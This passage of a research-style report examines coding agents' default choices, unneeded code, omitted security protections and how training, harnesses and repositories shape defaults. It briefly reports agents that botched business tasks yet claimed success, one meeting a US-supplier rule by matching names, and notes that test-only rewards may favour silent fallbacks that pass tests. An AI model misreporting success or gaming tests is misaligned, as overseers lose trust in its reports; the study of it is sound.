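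The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Of the agents' extra edits, 61% were tests, 21% code and 13% documentation. Many of the tests were useful. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

Whether agents wrote more unneeded code than developers depends on what counts as needed:

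| A block of code is needed if removing it... | Agents' code needed | Developers' code needed |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or undoes behaviour that the developer's patch shares | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes the program's behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The second standard favours the developers, although it looks like the strictest comparison. A developer's block always matches the developer's own patch, so it counts as needed whenever it has any effect, while an agent's block counts only if the developer made the same choice. Like Wang and colleagues' judges, this standard treats the developer's solution as the right one. The agents do slightly better in the first and third rows, which don't rely on that assumption.

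About 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded by the first standard. Removing them changed the program's behaviour in 89% of the cases the researchers could test, for instance by letting through an error that the patch had suppressed. A reviewer therefore can't assume such blocks are harmless and skip them.

Agents had more room to add code in DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that mostly involve building features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits there. The agents' code was about as necessary as the developers', but models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unnecessary code.

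Goel and colleagues also tried to remove the excess without the task's own tests, which a real project wouldn't have. When they asked each model to justify every block of its patch, about two thirds of the code it dropped was unneeded, but this was only a third of all the unneeded code. They also tried removing every block if the agent's and the project's tests still passed without it. This found two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Removal is therefore a good way to choose which blocks to ask about, but too unreliable for deciding which to delete.

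### Security settings left to the agent

Agents that guard against impossible failures can still leave out protection against likely ones. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had each agent build the same web application through six requests, covering login, file uploads, search, administration, messages from an outside service, and production settings. The requests described the features but left many security choices open. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 and Codex ran GPT-5.4. Each agent built the application three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, for a total of 12 sessions.

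Ong and Vikati then ran 33 tests on each application. Eight of them looked for protection that no request had mentioned.

| Unrequested protection | Sessions that had it |
|---|---|
| Login errors don't reveal who has an account | 12 of 12 |
| Users can't reach files outside the intended folder | 12 of 12 |
| The search handles negative page numbers | 12 of 12 |
| The site rejects a one-letter password | 3 of 12 |
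| The site slows down repeated failed logins | 0 of 12 |
| Three standard security headers (instructions to the browser) | 0 of 12 for each |

Zero in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 24% (95% Wilson interval), and the 12 sessions mix two agents and two frameworks. Many companies also limit logins in a gateway in front of the application, so they would not need the agent to do it, but the requests mentioned no such gateway.

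The framework affected the results more than the agent did. On the 25 tests of stated requirements, Claude Code passed 96% in every FastAPI session and Codex passed 92%. In Next.js, both agents' scores ranged from under 61% to about 90%. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to protection that FastAPI supplies automatically. In two of three Next.js sessions, Claude Code's upload page accepted .exe programs, although the request was to accept only CSV and JSON files. FastAPI also has risky defaults. For example, it publishes a page that fully describes an application's interface, and both agents left that page open to anyone.

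Claude Code usually installed a well-known security package, while Codex relied more on the language's standard library. Both made sound choices for storing passwords. But in two of its six sessions, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens, the signed data that proves who a user is. The Python version compared signatures in a way that could in theory leak information through timing. It also ignored the field that names the signing algorithm, which is dangerous only if the rest of the code uses a token's contents to decide how to check it.

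Packages have their own risks. In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a very popular JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. The choice between a package and custom code therefore depends on who will review the code and who will monitor the package for problems.

Five automatic scanners found nothing wrong in any of the 12 sessions. They look for known patterns in code and known faults in packages, so they don't detect a missing login limit. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 170 confirmed cases in which passing tests hid a security flaw in an agent-based system, and omitted protection is one of its three main categories. The best check is again to attempt what the safeguard should prevent. Entering twenty wrong passwords in a row will show whether the site limits login attempts, and opening the interface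 description without logging in will show whether strangers can read it.

DryRun used its own code-review agent to scan two applications before and after Claude, Codex and Gemini added features, again without security guidance. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, a game that began with no issues ended with six to eight. A web application that began with nine ended with 13 in Claude's version, 11 in Gemini's and eight in Codex's. The counts don't reflect severity, but the game's result is hard to dismiss because all of its issues were new.

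### Whether newer models add less

Older measurements are weak evidence about current agents. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) scanned Java solutions to 4,442 tasks by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4. About 90% to 93% of the issues were code smells, such as unused code, and the rest were bugs and security flaws. Sabra and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the scanner, found no direct link between passing tests and having fewer issues. The ranking of models depended on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 had more issues per passing task than the small model OpenCoder-8B (2.11 against 1.45) but fewer per thousand lines (19 against 32), because it wrote three times as much code.

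The code may have improved since then. Anthropic reported in 2026 that many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about as good. The company is judging its own product, but the opinion comes from engineers who have to maintain the code.

Measurements of unneeded code show no such steady progress. Wang and colleagues found that newer models wrote longer patches relative to the reference. In Goel and colleagues' data, the share of needed code rose from 87.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.3% for Haiku 5.5. It fell from 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 92.1% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 79.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The error margins overlap in all three comparisons. Differences between model families are much clearer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks, about 81%, but Gemini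 left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

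## Tracing a default to its source

A team can edit an instruction file in a minute but can't retrain a model, so it helps to know where a default comes from. It may come from the model's pretraining, its post-training, the harness, the code already in the repository, or deliberate influence by vendors. Several of these can favor the same choice, and a high pick rate alone doesn't show which ones produced it.

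### Frequency in pretraining data

A model does best in pretraining when the probability it gives each continuation of a text matches how often that continuation occurs in its data. If 60% of the relevant projects in the data use PostgreSQL, a perfectly trained model that samples from its probabilities will choose PostgreSQL about 60% of the time. Frequency alone can therefore explain why a model picks a popular tool most often, but not why it picks that tool 95% of the time, unless about 95% of the relevant projects in the data use it.

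Rewording a request usually leaves an agent's pick unchanged, which is partly why Ong considers training data the strongest influence on picks. But rewording doesn't change the post-training or the harness either, so the result fits those causes equally well.

Frequency in the training data doesn't easily explain these picks on its own. In Amplifying's February runs, Claude Code chose the testing tool Vitest in 59% of answers about testing and the older Jest in 4%. For managing an application's state, it picked Zustand in 57 of 88 answers and never picked the older Redux. The older tools have had years longer to accumulate public code. Ong's explanation is that agents follow recent data. That may be right, but if we attribute old tools' wins to frequency and new tools' wins to recency, we can explain almost any result. Testing Ong's explanation means counting how often each tool appears in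 the data from each year.

Researchers can do this kind of count when the data are public. For *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted US state names in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with a probability for each, and the probabilities came close to the frequencies in RedPajama. When they simply asked for a state, Claude kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, but the contrast suggests a model can retain the frequencies in its training data even when its ordinary answers are much more concentrated.

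The kind of code in the training data may matter as well as the amount. Bao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching LLM to Reason* that programmers often write code for large-scale data, so a model that imitates it learns methods too complex for small inputs. In their example, a model must update and search parts of a short list. Working through an algorithm designed for long lists took 695 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a method the model chose itself reached the right answer in 236. This is one example about reasoning and involved no coding agent, but the argument is a plausible explanation of why an assistant might build a database for one person's notes.

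Researchers could run a controlled test by training copies of a small model on collections of code that differ only in how often one library appears, and then counting how often each copy picks that library.

### How preference training sharpens a preference

In preference training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters favour typical text because familiar things are easier to process. They argue that this typicality bias causes mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow towards its few most typical answers.

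Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before preference training, and *u*(*y*) its true quality. If raters also reward typicality, the reward is, apart from noise,

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* ln *p*(*y*),

where *α* is the strength of the bias. Training looks for a new distribution *q* that earns a high average reward without moving too far from *p*. It maximises

Σ *q*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *q*(*y*) ln[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)],

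where the second sum measures the distance between the two distributions and *β* sets the penalty for it. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the quantity

*u*(*y*) + *α* ln *p*(*y*) + *β* ln *p*(*y*) − *β* ln *q*(*y*)

must be the same for every answer. Solving for *q* gives

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^*γ* × exp(*u*(*y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

Any positive bias makes *γ* greater than 1. When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power matters. Suppose three equally good options start with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%:

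| Power *γ* | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

A power of 3 turns a moderate preference into a default, although nobody has judged the first option to be better. It also makes it harder for a better option to win. To become as likely as the first option, the third needs a quality advantage of *γβ* ln 6, which is three times as large at a power of 3 as without the bias.

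The table treats each option as a single answer, but a model can use the same library in many different ways. Suppose two libraries each account for half of a model's answers. The first always appears in the same snippet, which has a probability of 0.5, while the second appears in ten forms with a probability of 0.05 each. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125 for the first library and 10 × 0.000125 = 0.00125 for the second, so the first accounts for 99% of the answers once the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A tool that everybody uses in the same way could therefore become a default without being more popular than its alternatives.

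To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities, and both were clearly above zero. Using these values directly in the formula would be a mistake, because they depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and on probabilities averaged per token. They establish the direction of the effect but not the size of *γ* for any real model.

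The researchers also tracked how varied the poems written by Tulu 3, an open family of models, were at different stages of training. On a scale where higher means more varied, the base model scored 45.4% before fine-tuning. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. Typicality bias can account for only part of the narrowing, and the example answers probably matter at least as much.

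As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with their probabilities. After preference training, this kept about two thirds of the base model's variety in poems, so the less typical answers were still available in the model. The main experiments cover poems, stories, jokes, simulated conversations, factual lists and maths questions, but not code.

### How much of this holds for code

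*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that models give similar answers, but its main results don't include programming tasks either. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, most of them for creative writing, and examined more than 70 models. In the main experiment, each model answered each of 100 requests from this collection 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike. The results can't identify a cause because the models differ in their data and training in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

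*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a later re-analysis, weakens even the general finding. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they will score as similar even if their ideas differ. The re-analysis found that 20% to 32% of such pairs already scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the headline suggests.

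Models seem to use fewer algorithms than people. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) found that the code of 24 models had about 31% of the algorithmic diversity of human solutions, and about 70% with the best strategy for increasing variety. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared 20 correct human solutions with 20 correct model solutions for each of 100 easy programming problems. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a narrower range of algorithms, but they were more than twice as likely to be correct and their code was generally more efficient. The human solutions probably came from many people, so the comparison is between one model and a group whose members may each have had habits just as strong.

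Wu and colleagues suspect preference training, but they compared models before and after it only on book reviews. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a better comparison for code in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published a copy after each training stage, and measured how varied its answers were on 15 kinds of task, including three sets of coding problems.

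| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The changes are shares of the base model's variety, averaged over all the tasks. Think lost most of its variety while learning from examples written by just two other models. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost less at that stage, but it started from the partly trained Think model, which complicates the comparison. Both versions ended with about the same variety.

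For code, most of the lost variety was harmless because it came from a drop in wrong programs. A narrower range of correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one set of problems and 38% on another. However, the correct programs did become more alike in structure.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a similar result with 108 programming tasks that described an input and let the model decide what to do with it. Compared with base models, preference-tuned models produced more programs that ran and behaved differently from each other, because far more of their programs ran, but their code was less varied. For studying defaults, the variety of the code matters more, since two programs with identical behaviour can use different libraries. Narrowing isn't universal, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse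 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for some models and datasets, the answers are too varied.

Post-training may also add some of the unrequested structure. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions and reports that the trained versions tend to write unnecessary surrounding code, such as an extra conditional branch. Its close comparison concentrates on failed answers, so it provides little evidence of how common this is in working code.

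These studies mostly use short, self-contained programs. They give good evidence that post-training narrows what a model writes, but they don't measure which databases or frameworks it prefers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a specific default in fiction, one model's stock story about a lighthouse and a man named Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same search would work for an open coding model's default library. Retraining the model without those examples would then show whether they caused the default.

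### When passing the tests is the whole reward

Much of the later training for coding uses tasks that a program can check. Suppose a solution earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of solutions that use option *c* before this training, and *s*(*c*) the share of those that pass. With the same penalty *β* as before, the new share of option *c* is proportional to

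*p*(*c*) × [1 − *s*(*c*) + *s*(*c*) × exp(1/*β*)],

which is roughly proportional to *p*(*c*) × *s*(*c*) when the penalty is weak. If two databases start at 60% and 40% and always pass equally often, their shares don't change. If solutions with the first pass 90% of the time and solutions with the second pass 60% of the time, the shares become 69% and 31%. The reward favours the tool the model already handles reliably, and it ignores whether the project needed a database server at all.

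Some training, including Olmo 3's, has no such penalty. Any mix of passing solutions then gets the full reward, and the solution the model ends up favoring can depend on which one happened to succeed early. A reward based only on tests could also encourage silent fallbacks, because code that returns a plausible result instead of an error sometimes passes a test it would otherwise fail.

Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that training with rewards slightly reduces variety. Of two versions of the same base model, the one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88% of the original variety across all tasks, while the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. The two versions were also trained on different prompts, which could explain part of the gap. However, a version trained for longer on code was more varied than the base model on one set of coding problems.

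Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, make the bolder claim that training on code teaches agents to treat successful execution as success at the task. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 business tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. The agents had to write and run their own scripts. Claude scored above 80% on easy tasks, but on harder ones both agents made serious mistakes and still almost always reported success. One task allowed purchases only from American suppliers, and an agent chose suppliers with words such as "American" in their names, although the database recorded each supplier's country.

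The researchers argue that agents learn to rely on error messages, which a faulty script produces and a bad business decision does not. They inferred this from 20 test scenarios and did not train a model. The agents may have been overconfident simply because nothing in Odoo showed that they were wrong. To test the explanation, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding the first only for passing tests and also scoring the second on running costs or unneeded dependencies. If the explanation is right, the first copy should produce more misfits and report success more often when it has failed.

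### The harness and its instructions

A harness can influence choices through text that the user never sees. Hodgson (2025), in *Same Model, Different Results*, routed the messages between Claude Code and its model through a logging program. Besides the system prompt and 18 built-in tools, the log showed reminders that Claude Code inserts as it works. One contains a suggestion to use the to-do list and an instruction never to mention the reminder to the user.

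Text like this can have a large effect. Hodgson cites Anthropic's report that two safeguards, including a reminder to check files for malware, raised Claude's refusal rate for malicious coding requests from about 52% to 96% in some tests. The same mechanism applies to choosing a database, though that is a very different decision from refusing malware.

The installed software can also influence an agent's defaults. Codex's cloud environment includes several languages and database clients, and network access is off while the agent works, so the agent has good reason to use what is already installed. Ong suggests this as an influence but hasn't isolated it. Instructions can also leave some choices to the model's defaults. Claude Code's system prompt tells the model to use a project's existing libraries, which gives no guidance in an empty directory.

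Several experiments have changed the harness and kept the model:

- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task, but at most 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Each harness tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran.
- *Beyond the Model* (2026) added components to a simple harness one at a time. Helper agents for specific kinds of work increased one model's tool calls by 116% and another's by 73%.
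- *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran models on 570 tool-using tasks in two harnesses each. Qwen succeeded in only one of its two harnesses in 134 tasks, although its overall success rates were close. Some of those disagreements would probably also appear between two batches in the same harness.

These experiments are causal evidence that the harness changes how an agent works, what it costs and sometimes whether it succeeds. Their published results don't include which libraries or designs the agents chose. Ong's comparison of Claude Code with Codex counted choices, but it changed the model and the harness together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the differences.

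### Code already in the repository

A model predicts each piece of code from everything in its context, so examples from the repository directly make similar code more likely. This cause has the strongest evidence, because researchers can change the examples without changing anything else. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the agents almost always dropped their usual preference. The trials also included an instruction to follow existing conventions, so repeating them without it would show how much of the effect comes from the examples alone.

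*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with outside services. When a prompt included code that already used a service, models replaced it with another company's in only 2% of 571,057 responses. When they had to add a function or a unit test, they did so in 0.3%. Replacements were most common when models translated or debugged code, which often involves rewriting it. The same models had strong preferences when they started from scratch, so existing code usually overrode those preferences.

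An instruction file in the repository works similarly. Ong mentions an engineer at the car marketplace Cars24 who reported about 70% fewer suggestions of the wrong architecture after adding a good CLAUDE.md. That is one person's estimate, but any team can test it by running the same tasks with and without the file.

### Influence by vendors

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested whether models favour particular companies' services. They chose 30 situations in which a program needs an outside service or library, such as speech recognition or sending email, each with at least five providers. From these they built 17,014 prompts for writing, debugging, translating and otherwise changing code. Seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave 591,083 usable responses.

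The researchers used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the choice of providers was in code written from scratch. The index is 0 when all providers appear equally often and approaches 1 when one provider accounts for every appearance. The median was 0.80. With ten providers, that could mean the top four have shares of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% and the other six have none. Speech recognition was the most concentrated, with Google's services in 98.6% of DeepSeek's responses.

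A high index doesn't prove bias, so the researchers also compared the models' picks with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%, but in the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon appeared more than 30% of the time and Azure only 2%. The comparison is rough because the prompts asked for "open-source services", while market shares mostly reflect what companies pay for. Sharpening could also turn a small difference in the data into a large one. If the two companies' shares of the training data matched their market shares, raising those shares to a power of about 8 would produce the gap in the models' code.

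Gemini preferred Google in 8 of the 15 situations that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all served. This may not be favouritism, because Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon. Catal and colleagues used a better test for favouritism, subtracting the preferences of models from companies with no stake in the provider, and still found a bias. A company could produce such a bias unintentionally, for instance by training on its own documentation. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had no access to the training data and say that they couldn't identify the source.

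Some vendor influence is deliberate. Vercel publishes more than 40 rules for writing React code, which a developer can install in several agents with one command. OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-5 recommends a particular set of web tools, including Next.js and Tailwind. Ong describes these as channels of influence but doesn't measure how much they change agents' picks. The effect of installed rules is simple to test by giving an agent the same open briefs with and without the rules, in random order, and comparing the pick rates. The effect of a guide or documentation site that has entered the training data is much harder to isolate, because that requires training a model without that text.

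### Separating the causes in practice

Each comparison below changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. The last column covers only the studies described above.

| Suspected cause | What to compare | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | An empty repository and one that uses a different option | A causal effect on technical choices |
| Harness | One model in several harnesses | A causal effect on cost and behaviour, with choices not counted |
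| Post-training as a whole | Base and post-trained versions of one model | Narrower output, including code, but measured on short programs |
| Raters' typicality bias | Preference training with and without a correction for typicality | A measured bias and a derivation, not tested on code |
| Test-only reward | The same training with and without a second measure of quality | A small loss of variety, and a plausible story about the rest |
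| Pretraining frequency | Models trained on data with different shares of one option | A plausible story that fits many of the picks |
| Vendor influence | An agent with and without the vendor's rules or tools | A measured preference for some providers, with its source unknown |

The repository and the harness are the easiest sources to test, and a team should vary both in the same experiment. Suppose that in each of two harnesses, an agent picks PostgreSQL in 18 of 20 runs from an empty directory, but in only 1 of 20 when the repository already uses SQLite. The harness then has little visible effect on the default, and existing code can override the default. If the results instead differ between harnesses only in the populated repository, one harness may be passing less of the existing code to the model.

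A base model continues text and may not follow a request, so a comparison with its post-trained version should give both the same half-finished file, such as a list of a project's required libraries that stops before the database library. Both should also run at a temperature of 1, because a lower temperature makes the model's likely choices even more likely, much as typicality bias does.

The pick rates can then test the sharpening theory itself. For two equally good options *a* and *b*, the formula predicts

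ln[*q*(*a*)/*q*(*b*)] = *γ* × ln[*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*)],

with the same *γ* for every pair. In the earlier example, the first option was twice as common as the second before training and 8 times as common afterwards. The second was 3 times as common as the third and became 27 times as common. Both ratios are cubed, as they should be if *γ* is 3. If a rare option overtakes a common one, sharpening alone is an unlikely explanation. Raters may have thought the rare option better, or the fine-tuning examples may have used it heavily. The check is approximate, because options with many different forms lose more than the formula suggests.

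Outsiders can trace a default to a particular part of training only with open models such as Olmo 3. With a closed model like Claude or GPT, a team can measure how much of a default comes from the team's own repository and harness. The rest comes from the model's training as a whole, and only the developer can break it down further.

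## Following a default through codebases and package ecosystems

A default matters more if it spreads beyond the project where an agent first used it, which could happen in four ways. Agents copy patterns already in a repository, many teams use the same few models, packages that agents choose may gain users and documentation, and the new code may end up in the training data of later models. Researchers have observed the first two. The idea that agents will narrow the range of software depends mostly on the last two, for which there is much less evidence.

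### How a choice could spread

Zhu and colleagues found that agents usually follow the code already in a repository, whether or not it suits the project. Agents also seldom add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that they did so in 6.1% of their contributions in C#, 2.8% in Python and only 0.1% in TypeScript, perhaps partly because they have trouble installing packages. An agent's library preferences therefore matter most at the start of a project.

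In *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*, Goedecke (2026) compared about twenty sources, such as plugin directories and game-mod sites, before and after coding agents became common in mid-2025. People now publish 2 to 20 times as much new software, depending on the source. In many sources, the number of new projects with a modest following roughly doubled, while the number of hugely successful ones hardly changed. Goedecke infers AI's role from the timing, because hobbyists rarely admit to using it.

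Many of these projects probably start with the same model. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted public commits (saved changes to a project's code) that carry a mark of a coding agent. From December 2025 to April 2026, Claude Code accounted for 886,122 of these 1,772,677 commits, or about half. Its true share may be lower, because the count misses agents that leave no mark. Excluding routine bots, the share of commits attributed to AI in the projects studied rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March.

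An agent's defaults may also affect which tools become popular. Ong and Vikati predict that as developers leave more decisions to Claude Code, "the stacks it chooses become the stacks." The website The Agentic Engineer describes a feedback loop in which more projects use the agent's pick, the training data reflects this, and the agent then picks the same tool more confidently. Nobody has measured this loop from end to end. Amplifying's surveys record what agents pick but don't follow the tools afterwards.

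Package downloads are hard to interpret as evidence of a default. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that downloads from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, grew by about 51% in 2025, so a package whose downloads rose by half that year only kept pace with the index. Automated tests also download the same packages repeatedly. A more informative test would compare the libraries in new projects started with and without agents, in the same month and for the same kind of application.

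There is better evidence for one part of the loop, that AI tools do better work with popular technology. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, gave five models 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, solved 79.8% of the problems on the first attempt in Python, but 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, which far fewer people use. The researchers also had three coding tools build 17 applications with six combinations of frameworks. The popular combinations usually worked within three attempts. SolidJS with Actix, the least popular, often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

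Popularity explains only part of this. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better in Rust than in C, although C ranked third and Rust thirteenth in the popularity index that Gu and colleagues used. Some failures may come from the experiment itself. About a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's C++ answers didn't compile, which is surprising for such a common language, and the researchers' program for removing comments may have damaged some of the code. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The researchers also didn't observe any developers switching to a popular language because of the gap.

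AI-written code has entered the public code that later models could learn from. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human ones and applied it to 31 million functions on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the functions that US contributors submitted at the end of 2024, up from almost none in 2020. The estimates for five other countries ranged from 11.7% in China to 24.3% in Germany. It remains unproven that this code strengthens defaults in later models, because companies can filter or reweight the code they train on, and outsiders can't see the effect.

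### A small feedback model

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose a database has 60% of existing projects. Agents make half of the choices in new projects and pick this database 77% of the time, while people make the other half and follow the existing share. The numbers are invented, but 77% is what a 60–40 split between two equally good options becomes at a power of 3 in the earlier formula for preference training. The database's share of new projects is then

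0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.685, or about 69%.

In general, if *s* is the old share, *a* the proportion of choices that agents make and *q* their pick rate, the next share is

*s*′ = *aq* + (1 − *a*)*s*,

which is higher than *s* only if *q* is higher than *s*. What happens after the first round depends on whether *q* changes. The middle column of the table keeps it at 77%. In the last column, a new model learns from each round of projects, and its training sharpens their shares by the same power of 3.

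| Round of new projects | Share if the pick rate stays at 77% | Share if each new model sharpens the latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 4 | 76% | 94% |

With a fixed pick rate, the share levels off at 77%. It approaches 100% only if each gain feeds back into the next model through the training data. Even then, the last column rises too fast, because real training data also contains years of older code. If each round adds a quarter as many projects as already exist, the first round raises the database's share of all projects only from 60% to 62%.

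Several things could halt the rise:

- Agents pick the database only as often as existing projects use it, so *q* equals *s*.
- People turn away from it. If they pick it 43% of the time, the share stays at 60%.
- Agents make few of the choices. If they made only 6.7% of them, matching their share of commits in March 2026, the next share would be 61%.
- A new model prefers something else.

The last of these has already happened in Ong and Vikati's tests, where a newer Claude model dropped Prisma for Drizzle. If agents in the example stopped picking the database, its share of new projects would fall from 60% to 30% in one round. A tool can therefore lose share as quickly as it gained it when many teams use the same model.

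### Fifty established projects

In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (October 2026) looked for homogenization, or growing similarity, in 50 open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python. All the projects began before 2021 and had at least 1,000 commits. The researchers compared snapshots from 2021, before ChatGPT existed; 2024, when developers may have been using language models; and 2026, when every project showed traces of coding agents.

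For 2021, they took all but the most trivial functions from each project, about a million in total. For 2024 and 2026, they took only functions added since the previous snapshot, about 100,000 and 90,000 respectively. They matched each function with the 20 most similar ones in the same project and scored the pairs in three ways. The models CodeBERT and CodeT5 estimated how similar the functions were in meaning, and a formula called CodeBLEU* compared wording and syntax.

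In Java, similarity was lower in both later periods than in 2021, by about 0.05 on the CodeT5 measure and 0.04 on CodeBLEU*, where identical functions would score 1. CodeBERT showed no significant change in Java, and none of the three measures showed one in Python. Code quality was stable or slightly better. An automatic scanner reported 7.3% fewer code smells per function in 2026 than in 2021 and an 11% lower estimate of the work needed to fix them. The changes in complexity, bugs and security were not statistically significant.

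The fall in Java may be partly an artefact of group size. A function is more likely to have a close match among the 20,000 functions of an average project in 2021 than among the 2,000 added later, which raises the 2021 scores. Comparing 2024 with 2026 largely avoids this problem because the two groups are similar in size. Between those years, similarity in Java barely changed. In Python, CodeBLEU* similarity rose in most projects, but the rise narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.063). With 25 projects per language, this result neither establishes nor rules out a rise.

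The bigger limitation for studying defaults is that Marchezan and colleagues compared functions only within each project. If two online shops built on different frameworks both move to FastAPI and PostgreSQL, the shops become more alike, but the functions within each one may be no more similar than before. These 50 projects had also chosen their languages, frameworks and databases long before agents arrived, which left few big decisions for a default to influence.

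The study is still useful evidence against the common fears that agents fill mature projects with near-copies of the same function and make the code measurably worse. It doesn't rule out that different projects are converging or that new projects use a narrower range of tools. It also had no comparison group of similar projects without agents, so we don't know whether agents contributed to the better maintainability scores.

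### AI-written code beside human code

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and human code from the same projects. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They then looked for human code of similar length in the same project and language, written before the project's first labelled AI code. Their AI-written sample contained 36,855 functions and other sections of code, and 7,471 whole files.

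| | AI-written code | Matched human code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines duplicated in another file | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Security and quality alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The two kinds of code differed very little on most measures of length, nesting and complexity, although the AI-written files had more comments. The low duplication makes it unlikely that AI tools mainly paste identical blocks from file to file. But a program that looks for copied lines would not detect that a thousand projects had all chosen Redis, so we can learn little from this result about the choice of libraries or architecture.

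People also edited files from AI-assisted commits more often over the following 30 and 90 days, though there was little difference after a week. A few commits accounted for much of this extra work.

These findings cover code that developers kept and labeled, possibly after cleaning it up. The data ends in December 2025, and most of the labels name general-purpose models such as ChatGPT rather than coding agents. The study by Mao and colleagues is therefore better evidence about code that people accepted from an assistant than about projects that an agent built from scratch.

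### Evidence from new projects

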